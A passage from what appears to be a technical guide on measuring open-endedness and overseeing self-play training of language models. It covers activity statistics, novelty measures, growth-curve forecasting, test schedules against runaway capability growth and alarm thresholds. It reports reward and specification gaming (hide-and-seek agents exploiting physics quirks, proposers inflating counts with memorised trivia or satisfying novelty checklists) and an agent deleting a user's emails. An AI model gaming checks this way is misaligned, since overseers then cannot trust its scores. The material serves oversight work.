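A third statistic, new activity, picks out components that have only just lasted long enough to count as useful:

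A_new = (sum of all counters between a₀ and a₁) / D.

The limits a₀ and a₁ lie just below and above the counter value that is equally likely to come from either run. In the toy example, counters of 2 or 3 occur 7 times in the real run and 10 times in the shadow. A counter of 5 occurs only in the real run. Counters of 4 occur twice in each, so the threshold is 4. At step 5, C has just reached the threshold, so new activity is 4/3, or 1.33. In the shadow, it is 4/4, or 1, at the same step, so the difference is 0.33.

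To apply these statistics to tasks invented by a language model, the overseer could compare tasks by solution method, as R-Diverse does, and treat each group of similar tasks as a component. The overseer would need to log when each group enters and leaves the training pool. The shadow would admit and drop the same number of tasks at random.

### Echo, the fossil record and Geb

Bedau and colleagues use the three statistics to sort evolving systems into classes.

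| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Every shadow run; Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| 2: bounded adaptive activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates, with certain other settings |
| 3: unbounded adaptive activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

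Echo is a model by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade, mate and gather resources. With almost no mutation, usually only one genotype exists at a time, and its counter rises by one at every step. Raw mean activity is misleading in this case, because it climbs for as long as the run lasts even though the shadow's climbs just as fast. With extremely high mutation, almost every child has a new genotype, so useful ones can't spread. Echo never reached class 3, but it reached class 2 at moderate mutation rates when agents interacted often and the "tax" on their resources was fairly high.

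Bedau and colleagues used two fossil data sets, one covering 7,111 families of organisms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. In both, diversity kept growing over the long term despite mass extinctions. The comparison with Echo is uneven, though. The fossil record has no shadow, so they assumed that any family that left fossils had been well adapted. Recent fossils are also easier to find than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity.

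A measure is "unbounded" here only if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, does not shrink towards zero. Diversity that grew forever, but only with the logarithm of time, would count as bounded. No finite run can prove whether a system is unbounded, because the definition concerns the limit as time goes to infinity.

Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system of the time was in class 3. Channon then reported in *Passing the ALife test* that his system, Geb, was the first to pass. Geb has no fixed fitness function, and its agents have neural networks and evolve in response to each other. The result led Channon to look for weaknesses in the test. He found two and proposed fixes, and in 2003 he reported that Geb also passed an improved version.

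Later work on Geb shows that a pass may mean little in practice. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) reports Channon's finding that the complexity of Geb's most complex individuals grows with the logarithm of either the world's length or the number of neurons allowed, whichever is lower. Geb can keep getting more complex, but raising both limits from 200 to 400 adds only about as much complexity as raising them from 100 to 200.

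### Does lasting mean useful?

Miconi objects that the statistics assume what they are supposed to detect. They treat a component that lasts unusually long as preserved by selection, but things can last for other reasons. On a beach where waves keep depositing random stones, for example, the hard stones outlast the soft ones. The hard stones would also last longer than those in a random shadow, although stones don't reproduce or inherit anything.

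Self-play has a similar problem. Suppose a system removes tasks from the pool once the solver has mastered them. A task with a wrong stored answer may never leave, so the tasks that stay longest could be the broken ones. The overseer should check the stored answers to long-lived tasks before treating their persistence as a sign of value.

Miconi also found that the 1998 paper gives two conflicting formulas for new activity. One adds up the counters in the window, and the other only counts how many there are. At step 5 of the toy run, the first gives 1.33 and the second 0.33. Later researchers have used both, so their figures may not be comparable.

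His alternative, fitness transmission, needs only a record of who descended from whom. He measures success by the number of grandchildren. If selection acts on inherited traits, successful parents should tend to have successful children. This can distinguish selection from drift but not innovation from stagnation, because a population that selection keeps from changing also scores highly.

A newer version of evolutionary activity looks at how quickly components spread. Michel and colleagues use it to study Flow-Lenia, a simulated world of flowing matter in which each piece of matter carries its own rules of behaviour. If p_i(t) is the share of matter carrying rules i at time t, they add up

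(p_i(t) − p_i(t−1))²

for every step at which that share rises. Squaring makes sudden growth count for much more than slow drift. A rise from 10% to 40% in one step adds 0.09, whereas the same rise in 30 equal steps adds only 0.003. The result therefore depends on how often one takes measurements. It also keeps growing if two old strategies endlessly displace each other, so an overseer shouldn't use it alone in a run that might be cycling.

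### Four measures in MODES

Emily Dolson and colleagues released the MODES toolbox in 2019 to measure four aspects of open-endedness separately: change, novelty, complexity and ecology. To remove most of the noise before measuring, it keeps only the individuals at each checkpoint whose descendants are still alive some time later. It also reduces each genome to the parts that affect fitness, so two genomes that differ only in useless code count as the same type.

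Change is the number of types at the current checkpoint that were absent at the previous one, while novelty is the number that have never appeared at any earlier checkpoint. The difference matters most when a run is cycling, as in this invented example.

| Checkpoint | Types left after filtering | Change | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, Q | – | – |
| 2 | Q, R | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | R, P | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | P, Q | 1 | 0 |

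Complexity is the number of parts that matter in the most complex surviving type. Ecology measures how evenly the population is spread over different types, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of type i. Two equally common types give 1 bit, and a 90–10 split gives 0.47 bits. Without this measure, a population that a single type had almost taken over could look as varied as a balanced one.

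The filter requires a full record of ancestry and a test of which parts of each individual contribute to its fitness. In Avida, researchers can disable an instruction and see whether the program does worse. The test is much harder to run on a neural network, where a skill may depend on millions of weights. In competitive coevolution, the result also depends on the opponents, since a defence looks useless when no opponent uses the attack it stops.

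The idea behind the complexity measure is still useful for generated tasks. For example, Bailey and colleagues' padded theorems would seem more and more complex if measured by length, but one can delete most of the "or" clauses without affecting the proof. Counting only the parts the proof needs would show little or no growth.

### Challenges both created and solved

POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains simulated walkers on obstacle courses that it also generates. Each walker has its own course, and the courses change by small mutations. From time to time, POET moves a walker to a different course. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that these transfers let walkers eventually master courses they can't learn by training on them directly.

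The 2020 follow-up, Enhanced POET, measures progress by counting new environments that the system has created and solved. A course qualifies if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current and archived walkers when it first appears, and if a walker later solves it. Suppose a run generates 100 courses, of which 55 are too easy and 20 are too hard. If walkers later solve 18 of the remaining 25, the count rises by 18.

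The count levelled off with the original course generator, which could vary only a few kinds of obstacle. With a new generator that could produce much more varied terrain, the count was still rising when the runs ended. This suggests that the original system levelled off because it ran out of new courses, not because it could no longer learn.

The count excludes random nonsense because no walker ever solves it. The archived walkers also make it hard for the same challenge to be counted twice when a run cycles. For an equivalent count with a language model, the overseer would test every new task on the saved solvers, then record whether a later solver's answer matches a verified one. With 20 saved solvers and eight attempts each, every task requires 160 attempts, so the overseer may need to use a sample.

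Memorisation is the main way to inflate this count. A proposer could keep inventing arbitrary facts, such as code words for numbers, and asking about them. If the tasks are hard but not impossible to guess, each one qualifies at first, and the solver then learns the fact in training. The overseer can prevent this by counting a task as solved only if the solver also succeeds on a related task it hasn't trained on.

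### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness without reference to evolution. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as programs, game strategies or scientific papers. An observer studies the first t artifacts and then tries to predict a later one, number T, with expected error E[ℓ(t, T)]. The system is open-ended for that observer if the artifacts are both novel and learnable.

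Novelty means that however much the observer has seen, there is always something harder to predict further ahead. For every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability means that seeing more of the past always helps. For every t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In a table of prediction errors, the numbers should increase from left to right and decrease from top to bottom, as these invented numbers do.

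| Artifacts seen | Error on artifact 40 | Error on artifact 60 | Error on artifact 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| 20 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 30 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Steady random noise is not novel in this sense. If each artifact is a random digit, an observer soon learns that all ten digits are equally likely. The expected error is then 3.32 bits for every future digit, so later digits are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If the source keeps switching to new and unrelated kinds of noise, each switch may surprise the observer, but the sequence isn't learnable because earlier noise doesn't help to predict later noise.

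A finite set of puzzles also eventually fails the novelty test. Among 1,000 puzzles, one must be the hardest for the observer to predict, and no harder one can follow it. Hughes and colleagues argue similarly that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset.

The strict definition covers an endless sequence, so "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" also allows a time limit. Its example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. AdA kept acquiring surprising new skills for about a month of training, and then the novelty began to level off.

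The definition has a loophole when error is totalled over a whole artifact. Suppose each artifact is a series of flips of the same coin, which lands heads 90% of the time, and each series is longer than the last. Later artifacts have a higher total error because they contain more flips to predict, but the error on any given artifact falls as the observer sees more earlier flips and gets better at estimating the coin's bias. Both inequalities can therefore hold, although nothing interesting is happening. Measuring the error per flip removes the apparent novelty. Hughes and colleagues suggest subtracting an estimate of the unavoidable randomness, which would also help here.

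### Who is the observer?

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them, but an engineering student finds them both surprising and instructive. A program learning Go would never surprise someone who knew perfect play. It would surprise an average player early on, but that player would eventually stop being able to learn from it.

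An overseer therefore has to choose the observer and the way of measuring error before looking at the run. For safety, people are the natural choice. If a panel of experts studies more and more of the run's output and still gets no better at predicting what comes next, the run may be producing noise, or it may have gone beyond what they can understand. In either case, the experts can no longer give informed oversight.

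Expert panels are slow, so the overseer might also use a small language model as an observer. The overseer could train copies on the first 10, 20 and 30 batches of tasks, for example, and measure how well each predicts later batches. This requires keeping every batch in order. A table of real results will contain some exceptions by chance, and Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version of learnability in which the error only has to be unlikely to rise as the observer sees more batches.

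A good result still doesn't show that the learner has explored everything important. Hughes and colleagues point out that self-play at Go counts as open-ended for human experts, even though amateurs can learn a simple strategy that defeats such programs.

### Kinds of things nobody listed

Every count of components requires researchers to decide what to count before the run starts, so it may miss a truly new kind of thing. For example, someone counting types of single cells might have no category for an animal. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 1998.

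They replied that a major innovation at one level usually affects the others. The origin of multicellular life, for example, would have caused a burst of new cell types. This is plausible, but such a burst would only suggest that something had happened, and someone would still have to identify the innovation.

Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, distinguishes three kinds of novelty. For simulated creatures, a new leg length is exploratory novelty, because the existing description already covers it. Walking, in creatures that had only slithered, is expansive novelty, because it requires a new description but still falls under the existing concept of moving over land. Flight is transformational novelty, because it requires a new concept. A fixed list of leg lengths would record the first kind but could miss the other two. Taylor nevertheless warns against dismissing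 exploratory novelty, because there may be too many possible combinations to exhaust in the lifetime of the universe.

Endless variety can also be trivial. Packard and colleagues describe a simple model by Arend Hintze that keeps producing new entities, all of them statistically much the same. It may be better to identify the categories after the fact. They also describe a study of patents in which a learning algorithm worked through the records in order and detected new clusters of technology as they formed. The number of clusters depends on the algorithm's settings, so an overseer using this method should keep the settings fixed and use the same ones for the shadow run.

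López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, add that a component's function can change while its counter keeps running, and that some of the MODES measures make sense only in Avida. Their own measure, Ω, is based on how a system moves between recurring patterns. It tends to zero if the system settles into one pattern forever or never repeats anything, which rules out both frozen states and noise. It is higher when the system spends long periods in several different patterns. But because Ω depends on recurrence, a run that cycles among a few old strategies might score well.

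### Models as judges of novelty

Language models can recognise kinds of novelty that nobody specified in advance, because they have learned many human ideas about what is interesting. A 2023 system called OMNI used a language model to judge which tasks were worth learning. Researchers have since built several more detailed tests of novelty that use language models as judges.

In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten language models to describe alien creatures. Three other models labelled ten biological features in each description as typical of Earth or a departure from it. On every feature, models given the basic prompt departed from Earth's patterns more often than 100 human participants did. That may reflect real imagination, but it also shows that a language model can easily satisfy a checklist of departures. A proposer in training could learn to satisfy every item,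 and a fixed list again misses the kinds of departure that aren't on it.

*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) builds a list of common ideas for each task instead of using a fixed list. It collects other models' answers to the same creative brief, finds the ideas they share, and asks a judge whether a new answer repeats, transforms or avoids them. An overseer could adapt this by using all of a proposer's earlier batches as the source of common ideas. The judge would need to see the old ideas and the new tasks. Its verdict should count only for tasks that pass the validity checks, because a nonsensical task would also avoid the common ideas.

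*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of open-endedness with such models. The researchers recreated Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing which ones should produce mutated offspring. Users of the original site published at least 9,758 images in about eight years. In the recreation, vision-language models, which can interpret pictures, replaced the users. In each session, a model chose parents from 15 images at a time for 20 generations, then published one result. Separate copies of the model rated published images from 1 to 5.

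They measured how well the archive covered a list of 1,824 common objects and how widely its images were spread out. To measure the spread, they converted images to points in a space where similar images are close together, picked 100 widely separated points, and found how large a sphere around each one had to be to cover the rest. They did the same with captions written by a model. Higher scores are better in all three columns.

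| Who chose the images | Coverage of common objects | Visual spread | Spread of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Default models | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Models with 1,000 different personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

The default models did better than random choice at producing recognisable objects, but their images were hardly more varied. A reader could not tell this from their visual spread score of 0.614 alone. Giving the models different personalities increased the spread, but it also filled the archive with nondescript and noisy images. Earle and colleagues thought the human archive was more evocative and diverse than any model's, and that people took bolder steps from one image to the next.

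An overseer who uses a model as a judge should therefore also give it tasks from a random shadow run, reworded copies of old tasks, and some tasks that people have confirmed are new in kind, all without labels. If the judge rates the random or reworded tasks as highly as the confirmed new ones, its scores are not evidence of innovation. The judge should stay frozen so that scores from different months are comparable, and, as with any held-out test, its scores should not affect the proposer's reward.

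## Checking for runaway capability growth

A run that keeps producing new and useful things can still improve too fast for its overseers. Runaway growth means that capability rises faster than they can test it and respond. The same run could therefore be runaway growth for a team that tests every three months and manageable for one that tests every night.

Because of the Red Queen effect, relative scores can't show runaway growth. In the numbers game, two populations that improve together each win about half their contests, whether they gain 1 point per generation or 10. Elo ratings do better because they compare a learner with its past versions. But Baker et al. (2019) point out in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* that a rising rating doesn't show whether the learner has found something new or improved an old skill. A rating also doesn't show how close the learner is to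 a dangerous capability.

### Fitting a growth curve

The overseer therefore has to measure speed with held-out tests, by scoring saved copies and plotting the scores against the computation used so far. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted such results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

- C is the computation used so far, for example in GPU hours.
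- R(C) is the score at that point.
- R₀ is the score at the start.
- A is the plateau, which the curve approaches but never reaches.
- C_mid is the computation at which the run has made half of its eventual gain.
- B is the steepness. Between a quarter of C_mid and four times C_mid, a run goes from 20% to 80% of its eventual gain if B is 1, and from 6% to 94% if B is 2.

Steady exponential growth never plateaus. If the score R doubles with every d units of computation C, then R(C) = k × 2^(C/d), where k is the starting value.

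Early in a run, the two curves can be almost identical. In this invented example, the score is the length, in hours, of the tasks a learner can manage, and the run uses the same amount of computation every week. The saturating curve has R₀ = 1, A = 7, C_mid = 10 and B = 2. The exponential curve starts at 0.86 and doubles every 3.7 weeks.

| Week | Saturating growth (hours) | Exponential growth (hours) |
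|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 1.83 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 36 |
| 40 | 6.6 | about 1,500 |

For the first five weeks, the curves differ by 2% or less, much less than the error of any realistic test. By week 20, one learner is near its limit and the other is six times as capable.

An overseer who knows that growth will level off still can't tell early on where. When C is far below C_mid, the formula is approximately R₀ + (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B, so the overseer can estimate the ratio of A − R₀ to C_mid^B from the data, but not either value separately. In the example, a plateau of 25 hours with C_mid at week 20 would change the first three results by about 2% at most.

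The same thing happens with real data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which every doubling of computation adds the same number of points, with no plateau. Both fitted the training results with an average R² above 0.99. The plateau usually appears only beyond the point where most runs stop. In mathematics, predictions were reliable up to about twice the computation already used, but they were less reliable in coding and planning.

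To fit the curve, Bailey and colleagues set R₀ to the first measured score and chose the other three values to minimise the squared errors. They ignored the first 100,000 generated answers, because the quick gains there were not typical of the rest of the run. To check the result, they fitted the curve again without the last 30% of the data. The estimated plateau fell by only 1.6%, so the run had probably gone on long enough to locate it. An overseer using this method should replace their score, which was the share of training problems solved at least once. That share can never go down, so it would hide forgetting. Khatri and colleagues used held-out problems of the same kind as the training ones.

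The overseer can test forecasts by hiding the last third of the results, fitting each curve to the rest and checking which curves predict the hidden part. This is a better test than R², because a high R² is no reason to trust a forecast. If several curves pass, the overseer should plan for the one that grows fastest.

### How often to test

A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so on a fixed test every learner eventually seems to level off, however fast it is improving. A testing schedule therefore needs a scale without a ceiling. The best known is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

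Suppose capability doubles every D, and the overseer wants to act before it reaches some limit. The alarm sits a factor m below the limit. Capability then has to double log₂(m) times to get from the alarm to the limit, which takes D × log₂(m). In the worst case, the learner passes the alarm just after a test, so nobody notices until the next one. The schedule is therefore safe only if

test interval + response time < D × log₂(m).

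The response time runs from the start of the test until someone has frozen the learner, including any time spent debating the result.

| Doubling time D | Limit is 2 times the alarm | 4 times | 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 14.4 months |
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 2 days | 2 days | 4 days | 8 days |

If capability doubles every two weeks and the alarm is set at a quarter of the limit, capability will reach the limit four weeks after it passes the alarm level. An overseer who needs three weeks to respond would therefore have to test more than once a week. If the response took four weeks, no testing schedule would be safe, and the overseer would have to respond faster or set the alarm lower.

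The figure of 3.6 months comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It describes successive models that differ in their data, methods and computation, so the overseer can't use it to set the schedule for a single training run. A run might double its capability in days and then stop improving. The overseer has to estimate D from the run's own held-out results.

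D can also change. The original METR paper, which covered 12 models released between 2019 and 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months. A schedule based on that figure would now allow twice as much time as it should. If doublings are getting faster, even the latest figure is too long. For example, if the first doubling takes 3.6 months and the next takes 80% as long, the two take 6.5 months instead of 7.2.

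### When the measurement is wrong

Errors in the test reduce the safety margin. If a test might understate capability by a factor of e, the right-hand side of the rule shrinks to D × log₂(m/e).

The uncertainty in these measurements can be large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly outgrown the tasks. If the alarm had been set at 12 hours and the limit at 48, the model could already have passed the limit when the alarm went off.

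In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by early March she thought this was far too low. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. They used new, harder tasks, so their result isn't directly comparable to her forecast.

The speed of growth seems easier to measure than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the overseer defined the limit in true working hours and the test understated the horizon by that factor, the 7.2 months in the table would shrink to 2.9.

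Equal multiples may not be equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. An overseer who measures D on a hard stretch of the scale could be surprised by faster growth when the learner reaches an easier one.

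Harder tests to replace outgrown ones also take time to build. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. For longer tasks, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost a million dollars.

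If a new test takes six months to build and capability doubles every 3.6 months, the learner will be 3.2 times as capable by the time the test is ready. The overseer should start building it while the current test can still measure a learner more than three times as capable as the present one. With a doubling time of two weeks, the factor would be about 8,000. Nobody can build tests that far ahead of the learner during such a run, so the tests need to exist before the run starts.

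### Sudden steps in a game of hide-and-seek

The rule assumes that capability grows smoothly, but it didn't when Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker saw any of them, while seekers earned the opposite. The arena contained boxes and ramps that agents could move and lock in place, and the hiders had some time to prepare while the seekers couldn't move. Agents received no reward for using the objects.

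| New behaviour | Appeared after roughly |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | The start of training |
| Hiders build forts from boxes | 25 million games |
| Seekers climb into forts using ramps | 100 million games |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away before the game starts | 110 million games |
| Seekers "surf" on top of boxes to reach the forts | 380 million games |
| Hiders lock every box before building | Later, in response to surfing |

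Surfing exploited a quirk of the simulated physics that let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. A seeker could get onto a box from a locked ramp, hold the box, and drive it across the arena while standing on it. Other agents also exploited flaws in the simulation. Some hiders, for example, left the play area while shielding themselves with boxes.

The standard setup took 34 hours to play 132 million games. At that pace, hiders learned to counter the ramps in less than three hours, but nearly three days passed before surfing appeared. Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last development. Anyone who stopped monitoring after two days without a new strategy would have missed surfing, the most surprising behaviour in the experiment.

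The rewards were a poor guide to what the agents had learned. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock all the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to do it. Measuring how far the boxes moved was more informative, but surfing increased that distance only slightly. The researchers also gave the agents five tests of skills such as memory and building. Memory improved during training, but performance on the building tests was unrelated to the stage the agents had reached. Scores on held-out tests could have changed smoothly without showing any of the steps in the table.

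An overseer should therefore watch a sample of actual games or answers at every test, looking for behaviour that no score records. It also helps to leave room for a jump in the safety margin. If the largest plausible step multiplies capability by j, the rule becomes

test interval + response time < D × log₂(m / (e × j)).

If m = 16, j = 4 and the test is accurate, the margin left after a step is a factor of 4, or two doublings. But nobody knows j in advance, and we can't infer its value for other kinds of training from an experiment with a single game.

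Small trial runs may also fail to reveal steps that appear in larger runs. With a quarter of the standard batch size (the amount of experience used for each update), the agents never got as far as locking the ramps.

### AI that does AI research

Capability can also grow faster when AI models help improve the training process. To measure part of this ability, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built *TasteVal*, a set of eight open-ended research tasks such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate model, the same in every test, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the tested model with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts working under the same conditions.

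Their main measure is the compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. They also compare the expert's and the model's final scores, regardless of how long each took.

| Measure | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, 2023 to December 2025 | 14.0 months | 6.6 to 54 |
| Compute multiplier, since December 2025 | 3.0 months | 1.7 to 5.0 |
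| Final score relative to the expert, 2023 to 2026 | 14.6 months | 8.4 to 29.8 |

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Whether progress has sped up depends on the measure. Models are getting faster at reaching what an expert achieves, but the quality of their final results is growing no faster than before. If the limit is set at four times the alarm level, the first trend leaves 6 months between the alarm and the limit, and the second leaves 29. Someone worried about runaway growth should plan for the shorter time, which could be as little as 3.4 months at the lower end of its interval.

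Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' final entries by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. None of the human entries did either, so this shows little about whether models are less inventive than experts. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half. With so few tasks, that fall could be chance, and there was no sign that the rate of improvement would differ.

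Evidence from inside AI companies is harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR examined Anthropic's internal data in October 2026. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up was probably due to AI, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump instead of lasting acceleration, but thinks the internal models rule that out.

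Outsiders can't fully assess this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), a critic of the idea of runaway self-improvement, also points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public.

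OpenAI's own figures are mixed. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. But it expects overall progress to be slower than its measurements of coding and experiments suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

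Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside companies with estimates based on METR's scale. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the trend predicted. Part of the gap may arise because some of the companies' tasks were impossible, an objection Naam discusses. His comparison is still a good reason to measure growth on the kind of work that worries the overseer.

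Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. If AI speeds up training but not the design of tests, overseers' tests will fall further behind the models' capabilities.

### Do closed loops run out?

Many self-play runs level off long before they become dangerous. R-Zero peaked in its second round, J-Zero levelled off when its Judge stopped learning, and POET stopped producing new obstacle courses until it got a better generator. Baker and colleagues doubt that hide-and-seek would produce anything beyond its six stages, because the arena allows a limited number of strategies. Bailey and colleagues say that earlier self-play methods for language models plateaued, although nothing limits such training in principle.

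On one view, this is what to expect from any closed loop. Liu and colleagues measured how much a model could learn from its own tasks and concluded that self-play needs a source of outside information to keep going. A model can't learn the boiling point of a newly made compound by setting itself Python puzzles, because neither the model nor the computer running the programs contains that fact.

The opposing view is that a loop can go very far when a program can check the answers. The rules of chess and Go fit on a few pages, yet programs trained on them through self-play became much stronger than human players. The rules already determined which moves were good, but finding those moves took an enormous amount of computation. Mathematics and programming offer the same opportunity because their answers are also easy to verify. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent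 acceleration was concentrated in those two fields and cautioned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

The two views mostly concern different kinds of knowledge. A closed loop can keep discovering the consequences of rules it can check, but it can't discover facts about the world that it doesn't already contain. An overseer should therefore expect growth to last longest in areas such as mathematics, programming and perhaps computer hacking, where a program can often check whether an attempt worked. Even there, a loop can stall for the reasons Bailey and colleagues found, such as the proposer writing pointless problems.

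Systems that rewrite their own software could also undergo recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the next one easier. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its success rate on software problems, but that alone doesn't show that it got better at improving itself. In AIDE², a more recent system from the start-up Weco, one agent rewrote another's code for eight days without human help. 虎嗅网's *AI自我改进研究拆解* (2026) reports that the rewritten agent beat a version that engineers had tuned for two years. 赵志民's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026) reports that the system kept seven successive improvements, which also helped on tasks it hadn't seen. But nobody has shown that the improved agent was better at making further improvements.

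Whether capability growth runs away depends on how much each round of improvement adds compared with the one before. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to a score, and each later round adds r times as much as the previous one. If r is 0.8, the gains shrink and the total approaches 10 / (1 − 0.8), or 50 points. If r is 1 or more, the gains don't shrink, and the total grows without limit. Lambert (2026) argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. Wen (2026), in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, finds that in limited settings some systems have improved how they make later updates, but that no study has shown reliable acceleration.

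An overseer can test for runaway growth directly by giving the original system and the improved one the same budget and the same fresh program to improve, repeating this several times, and comparing the gains on hidden tests. If the improved system consistently produces larger gains, the doubling time is likely to shorten and the testing schedule is already out of date.

A plateau can also end when something is added to the loop from outside, such as a larger model, a new tool or a better task generator. Growth may then restart at a speed that the old curve can't predict. After any such change, the overseer should discard the old estimate of D, then test frequently and assume growth will be fast until there are enough results for a new estimate.

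## Setting alarms, stopping rules and outside review

A long training run produces thousands of test results, and some will look bad by chance. Before training starts, the overseer needs rules for which results to act on and who decides what happens next. Otherwise the people who most want the run to continue may end up deciding what the bad results mean.

### What to save

A saved copy of the learner isn't enough to restart a run from an earlier point. Each checkpoint should also include:

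- the other models in the loop, such as the proposer and any judge
- the optimiser's state and the random seeds
- the task pool, the rejected tasks and the old opponents
- the data gate's code and settings
- a sample of complete games or answers, as well as their scores.

If the overseer restores an old learner but keeps the current task pool, the learner will train on any bad tasks in that pool. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) recommends logging every change a self-modifying system makes in a record that nobody can edit, and tagging the copies known to be safe.

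The overseer should also practise stopping the run and restoring an old copy. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the safety of open-ended AI, describes an agent that started deleting its user's emails after its working memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first. The user couldn't halt it remotely.

### Six alarms

Suppose a language model trains on tasks it invents, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. The overseer might set these alarms. The limits are example values, and real ones should come from a healthy trial run.

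| Problem | Reading | Alarm limit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of gradient | Groups of attempts that all score the same | Above 50% |
| Forgetting | Largest fall in accuracy on an old batch of tasks | Above 10 points |
| Invalid tasks or rewards | Solver's reward minus its accuracy on checked tasks | Above 0.30 |
| Stagnation | New tasks that repeat an old solution method | Above 60% |
| Fast growth | Length of task the solver completes half the time | Above 4 hours |
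| Loss of safeguards | Harmful requests the solver refuses | Below 90% |

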